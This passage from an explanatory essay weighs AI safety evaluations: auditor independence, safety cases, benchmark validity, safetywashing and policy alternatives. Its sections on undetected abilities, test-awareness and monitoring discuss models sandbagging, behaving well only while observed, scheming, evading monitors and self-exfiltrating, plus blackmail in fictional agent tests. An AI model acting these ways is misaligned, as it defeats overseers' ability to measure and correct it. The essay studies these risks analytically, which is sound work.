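The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of the measurements. These auditors reported much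 more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. Random assignment would be difficult in frontier AI, where only a handful of groups have the necessary skills. Rechecking may be the hardest part to copy, because an inspector can measure a chimney again but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the data.

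### Keeping both sides' secrets

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. The risk of theft is a fair reason for companies to limit what an evaluator may take off their premises, but a weaker reason to refuse to let it see something on site.

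Evaluators who work on a company's equipment may expose their private test questions, notes and plans to that company. A contract can forbid the company to read or train on this material, but a breach would be hard for the evaluators to detect. They could keep some tasks off the company's systems until the final test, then look for a leak by comparing scores on those tasks with scores on the rest, as they can with secret and public questions.

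## The case for and against managing risk by measurement

Developers and governments pay for tests, joint exercises and outside reviews because they believe the results will help them manage dangerous models. They could act without such results, for example by capping companies' computing power or by requiring the same safeguards for every model. METR, AISI and the leading developers have defended a large role for measurement. Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, set out many of the objections in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argued that tests are useful but should not be the main way of keeping AI safe. The models they discussed are now obsolete, but most of their objections don't depend on any particular model.

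### What supporters expect from measurement

Strong safeguards cost money and can slow a product down, so a company may be reluctant to adopt them for a danger that might never appear. Capability thresholds call for these safeguards only when there is evidence that a model has reached a specified level of capability. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, presents thresholds as a way to make safety and security keep pace with capabilities.

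Anthropic (2026) credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to build better safeguards. To meet the policy's rules on chemical and biological weapons, it developed more accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. Although Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, and nobody can know what it would have built without it, the safeguards exist.

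Supporters also want test results to give rival companies and governments a common set of facts. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a worrying result can build support for stricter rules. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade others to act, but it now admits that this mostly didn't happen. Its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which gave others little reason to act. The policies that set such thresholds spread more easily. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted ones similar to Anthropic's within months, and California and New York have begun to require developers to publish theirs.

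METR puts the most weight on early warning. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, its founder said the basic aim is that dangerous AI should not take the world by surprise. METR now adds that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. A useful warning therefore has to come before a model is dangerous. According to a comment in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion, Anthropic staff have used the term "yellow line" for the test score above which they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the real threshold. The gap between the yellow line and the real threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare.

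AISI emphasises checking what companies claim. An independent tester can confirm or contradict a developer's statements about capabilities and safety, and a government tester can also draw on the state's knowledge of national security threats. Measurement can expose exaggerated progress as well as hidden danger. For example, about 40% of one apparent improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change of harness. Outsiders could work this out because ARC Prize had published results from both harnesses.

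### Abilities that testers fail to find

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only reflect poor testing. Barnett and Thiergart's best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

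They also point out that a model can learn from the text it is given. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still pick up the missing skills from instructions or examples while it works. Testing each skill separately could then miss a danger that appears only when the skills are combined.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves offer a partial reply in the case of misuse. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. They can also have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and permission to train the model further on dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and they may not be enough against a government with many skilled hackers.

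The reply is weaker for an AI that pursues its own aims, because such an AI might use abilities that no human knows how to bring out. Google DeepMind is more optimistic in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), arguing that if a skilled person can't cause harm with a model's hacking ability, the model probably can't cause harm by hacking on its own either. This is plausible for today's well-understood attacks, but it assumes that the skilled person got the model to perform at its best.

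A misaligned model might also fail tests on purpose. DeepMind recommends watching how scores change from one model to the next, since a hacking score that stops rising while general coding ability improves would be suspicious. But if every model hid the same share of its ability, the trend would still be smooth. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, though this works only while models write down what they are doing.

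### No failures in 300 trials

Testing for bad behaviour has a further problem, which is that a model may misbehave too rarely for a test to catch it. Imagine that a model completes 300 independent trials without doing anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

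(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

That upper bound is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show it. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's hacking runs, these trials would cost $30 million for one model and one kind of failure.

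Even the 1% bound assumes the trials are independent. If testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaved the same way in the same scenario, they would effectively have only 30 trials, and the bound would rise to about 10%.

The calculation is also valid only if the test resembles real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, and the model fails at half of those, a million uses will include about 5,000 such failures. Running more trials of the same test would not reveal them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that, for severe harm, the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, so most assessments underestimate the worst case.

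Testers can do better by looking where failures are likely. If they know that a certain kind of request makes up 1% of use, and 300 trials of that kind produce no failures, they can estimate that it causes at most about 100 failures per million uses. Attackers are good at finding weak points. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI products. But a targeted search can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

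After release, developers can monitor real use, which provides a much larger sample than any test. This works well for minor harms, because the developer can fix the problem after the first few cases, but it is no help if the first case is a catastrophe.

A second line of defence makes a low failure rate easier to demonstrate. If the model misbehaves in at most 1% of uses and a monitor misses at most 1% of those cases, undetected misbehaviour occurs in at most one in 10,000 uses, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. Testers can check the monitor on 300 deliberately produced examples of bad behaviour instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. The independence assumption is the weak point, because a model trying to evade the monitor would misbehave when the monitor was likely to miss it.

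### Inability arguments and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long written them. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions in which the case holds. Unlike a bare test score, a safety case lets critics see which step they disagree with.

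Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example for hacking. It is an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument instead claims that the safeguards would stop the model, and a trustworthiness argument claims that it wouldn't cause the harm even if it could. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and because developers already relied on it, often without saying so. The argument has four steps:

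1. **Objective.** The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. **Risk models.** Experts identify the easiest ways the model could help an attacker. In one, it enables a technical non-expert to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. **Proxy tasks.** Testers choose safe tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, that need the same skills.
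4. **Evaluation.** The model, or a non-expert using it, does worse on these tasks than an apprentice would.

Each step can fail, and the template lists possible reasons, known as defeaters. The experts may have missed an easier attack, or the challenges may be a poor substitute for real hacking. Nobody can test for a type of attack they haven't thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch new ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper, adds a checklist of more general mistakes, such as assuming the conclusion or using a key term in two senses.

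If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four steps and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 66% sure of the whole argument.

The argument also weakens as models improve. Suppose apprentices solve 60% of the challenges. A model that solves 10% would probably still score below them even if its testers had missed a good harness, but a modest improvement in the harness could take a model that solves 50% above 60%. Once a model matches the apprentices, the developer has to rely on control or trustworthiness instead.

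Anthropic has already reached this point in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, since knowledge of biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

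Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers looked for weaknesses in DeepMind's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged the tests moderately good evidence about DeepMind's own tasks but weak evidence that the model would lack the abilities needed for scheming in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

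The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody had tried to hide anything. This contradicts DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

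Barrett and colleagues judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, though it may have been only a research exercise. Their objection about future models applies either way. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and the skills needed for stealth, but developers are working to create situational awareness and some of those skills because they make a model more useful.

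*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a later version of the case that relies mainly on control, and it recommends considering whether to drop the inability argument. Several objections that would defeat an inability argument alone do less damage to a case based on control, because the safeguards may still work. One unsolved problem with control is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. A developer that switches to control still needs tests, but more for its safeguards than for the model's abilities.

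### Scores that become targets

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A striking example of a score that would be easy to exploit comes from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would therefore have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

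F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that five scored lower than the program, even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy easily corrects this by averaging a model's success on safe and unsafe records, which gives the program only 0.5, the same as guessing.

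A harder problem to fix is that a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold could train its model to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Private questions and further training by outside testers make this more difficult, but they can't prove that the ability is gone.

Models themselves may also aim at the score. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, and recent models often mention that they might be in one. Barnett and Thiergart note that giving a model an apparently unobserved chance to do harm can reveal misalignment but can't show that the model is aligned. The newer methods of altering a model's awareness of being tested or comparing matched tasks only partly solve this problem. They can expose a difference in behaviour but can't rule one out in situations the researchers never tried.

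### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A developer might improve its safety scores just by making its model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave its name to the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The researchers combined chat models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by capability score, where 100% means an identical order and −100% means the reverse.

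| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text supplies the answer | 77% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't supply the answer | −37% |
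| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores were about as closely correlated with general capability as the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are with each other (about 82%). Where the correlation was negative, more capable models did worse, so a developer couldn't have improved those scores just by building a stronger model.

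A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, since a model that knows more does repeat fewer misconceptions. But a higher TruthfulQA score is poor evidence that a company's safety research has achieved anything, because the score would probably have risen without it. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

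How researchers score a test can decide its result. One example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20%. The Brier score rewards both correct answers and well-judged confidence, so it mostly tracks accuracy when researchers compare different models.

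Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found some of the same problems in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Whether a language model had graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than the subject of the test was.

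Part of the bias benchmark BBQ shows how a benchmark can mislead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to performance on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with new commercial models, so better reasoning could be mistaken for less bias.

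Safety benchmarks can be well made and still agree only weakly with each other. "Bias", for example, can refer to several different things, and a model may be good at avoiding one kind and bad at avoiding another. Models that scored well on refusal did tend to score badly on over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests), as the benchmarks' designers intended.

For AI agents, the link between capability and safety is less consistent. Wang and colleagues combined scores on two knowledge tests into a measure of capability and compared it with how 20 or 21 models behaved. Its correlation was 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, although this weakened to −0.16 with 40 models.

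The agent-safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results, as the scores for these four of the 18 models show. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Refusing or failing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resisting hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognising safe records as safe (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
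| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of that score may come from incompetence. Any safety due to incompetence would disappear as the model became more capable. A developer choosing a model by one of these scores could easily pick one that does badly on another.

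Small samples add to the confusion. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores, which looked like a strong trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

These studies undermine many claims of progress in safety, but they weaken the case for capability thresholds less, because a test of whether a model can help make a weapon is supposed to track capability. Ren and colleagues want designers of other benchmarks to publish how strongly their scores correlate with capability. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and find out fairly cheaply which other benchmarks it resembles.

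### Late tests chosen by developers

Many safety policies assume that a model will show weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this assumption can fail. The gap between the warning signs and the danger may be so small that a model crosses it between two tests, or the same improvement may cause both at once.

The first problem has worsened as progress has sped up. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that tests every six months should expect the horizon to grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. If a danger began at a certain time horizon, the company would have to set its warning line at less than a third of that horizon. Testing every three months would reduce the factor to about 1.8.

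Building the tests also takes time. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to add longer ones as models have improved. Anthropic's laboratory trial was out of date by the time it finished. The best response to these delays is to act before the tests give a definite answer. When its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway. A company can also act on the abilities it expects its next model to have, as Anthropic did when it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met.

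Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information, as Brundage and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most outside assessments use only public information, which rarely reveals whether someone toned down or withheld an unwelcome result.

Proposed reforms would let auditors choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees corporate auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outsiders test a model before the developer does, then review the developer's results and follow up.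 That way, the outsiders would choose their first tests without knowing which dangers the company considered important.

These reforms would make it harder to hide bad results. They wouldn't solve the technical problems, because an independent auditor who runs 300 trials gets the same 1% bound as the developer.

### When a pass makes things worse

Barnett and Thiergart's main worry about policy is false security. A company may treat a good test result as permission to release a model without the protection it would otherwise have added.

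A simple example shows how this could do more harm than not testing. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous and a test catches seven of them. The developer holds those seven back and releases the rest without safeguards, so three dangerous models reach the public. If it had skipped the test and given every model safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm, the expected harm would have equaled that of two dangerous models without safeguards. Doing both would reduce the expected harm to that of 0.6 such models.

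Keeping safeguards on models that pass the test protects against dangerous models that it missed. But it also burdens the 90 harmless models, and avoiding that burden was one of the main reasons for testing. How much the extra protection helps depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model, and nobody knows that rate for frontier AI.

Barnett and Thiergart would treat a bad test result as the latest point at which a company must act, but they don't think a good result shows that waiting is safe. Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this, since a company can still add safeguards before its model crosses one. The two sides disagree about whether companies under commercial pressure will do more than the threshold requires.

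Barrett and colleagues add that regulators and auditors in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices use product tests but also examine how a company designs its products, handles mistakes and changes its systems. Such scrutiny could catch an AI developer's careless release process even if the model had passed every test.

### Alternatives and what they would still need to measure

None of the main alternatives removes the need for measurement, but some need a less precise estimate of what a model can do.

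| Policy | What it avoids relying on | What someone still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit computing power | Testers finding each dangerous ability | Companies' use of chips, and how much they can achieve with it |
| Make developers pay for harm | Regulators predicting each danger | The damage, and the model's part in causing it |
| Pause development | Tests keeping up with new models | Whether companies have stopped, and when they can safely restart |
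| Require safeguards whatever the score | An accurate capability score | Whether the safeguards work, and which models need them |

**Limits on computing power** would restrict what companies can train or how many experiments they can run. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure dangerous abilities. But Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms or improvements after training could make models dangerous without more computing power.

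In Ajeya Cotra's rough model of progress at Anthropic, computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and AI has since raised the contribution from algorithms to three. Freezing the computing power used for training would reduce the total from four units to three, which is still 1.5 times the old rate of two. Halving the computing power for experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms by about 29%. A government that limited computing power would need capability tests to tell whether the limit was low enough, and would have to tighten it as algorithms improved.

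Liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, giving them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed. Courts would need evidence that the model had made a difference, which uplift studies measure. Insurers would need an estimate of the risk before any harm occurred. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

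A large enough disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay, which would weaken the company's incentive to prevent it. Liability could also discourage testing if a company feared that its results would be used against it in court. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, as long as it doesn't leave nobody liable.

A pause in development could begin on a fixed date or when a model crosses a red line. Barnett and Thiergart favour conservative red lines, with companies committing to halt development if a model crosses one, until they can make a better case for safety. The red lines would have to be well below the level of real danger because tests can miss so much, and outsiders would have to check that the company had stopped. Barnett and Thiergart expect strong pressure, once a line is crossed, to accept a quick,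 incomplete fix or to argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify a halt. Starting on a fixed date would avoid arguments over whether a test score justified the pause, but companies and governments would still have to agree on what evidence would allow work to resume.

**Safeguards applied regardless of test scores** would protect against abilities that testers missed. Barnett and Thiergart recommend that every frontier developer have several layers of security against thieves, dishonest employees and models that might try to copy themselves elsewhere. Developers would still have to test each layer by attacking it.

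One company may also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable governments is not yet possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt by itself from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still arranges the recommendations for the industry by capability threshold, so someone has to judge which threshold a model has reached.
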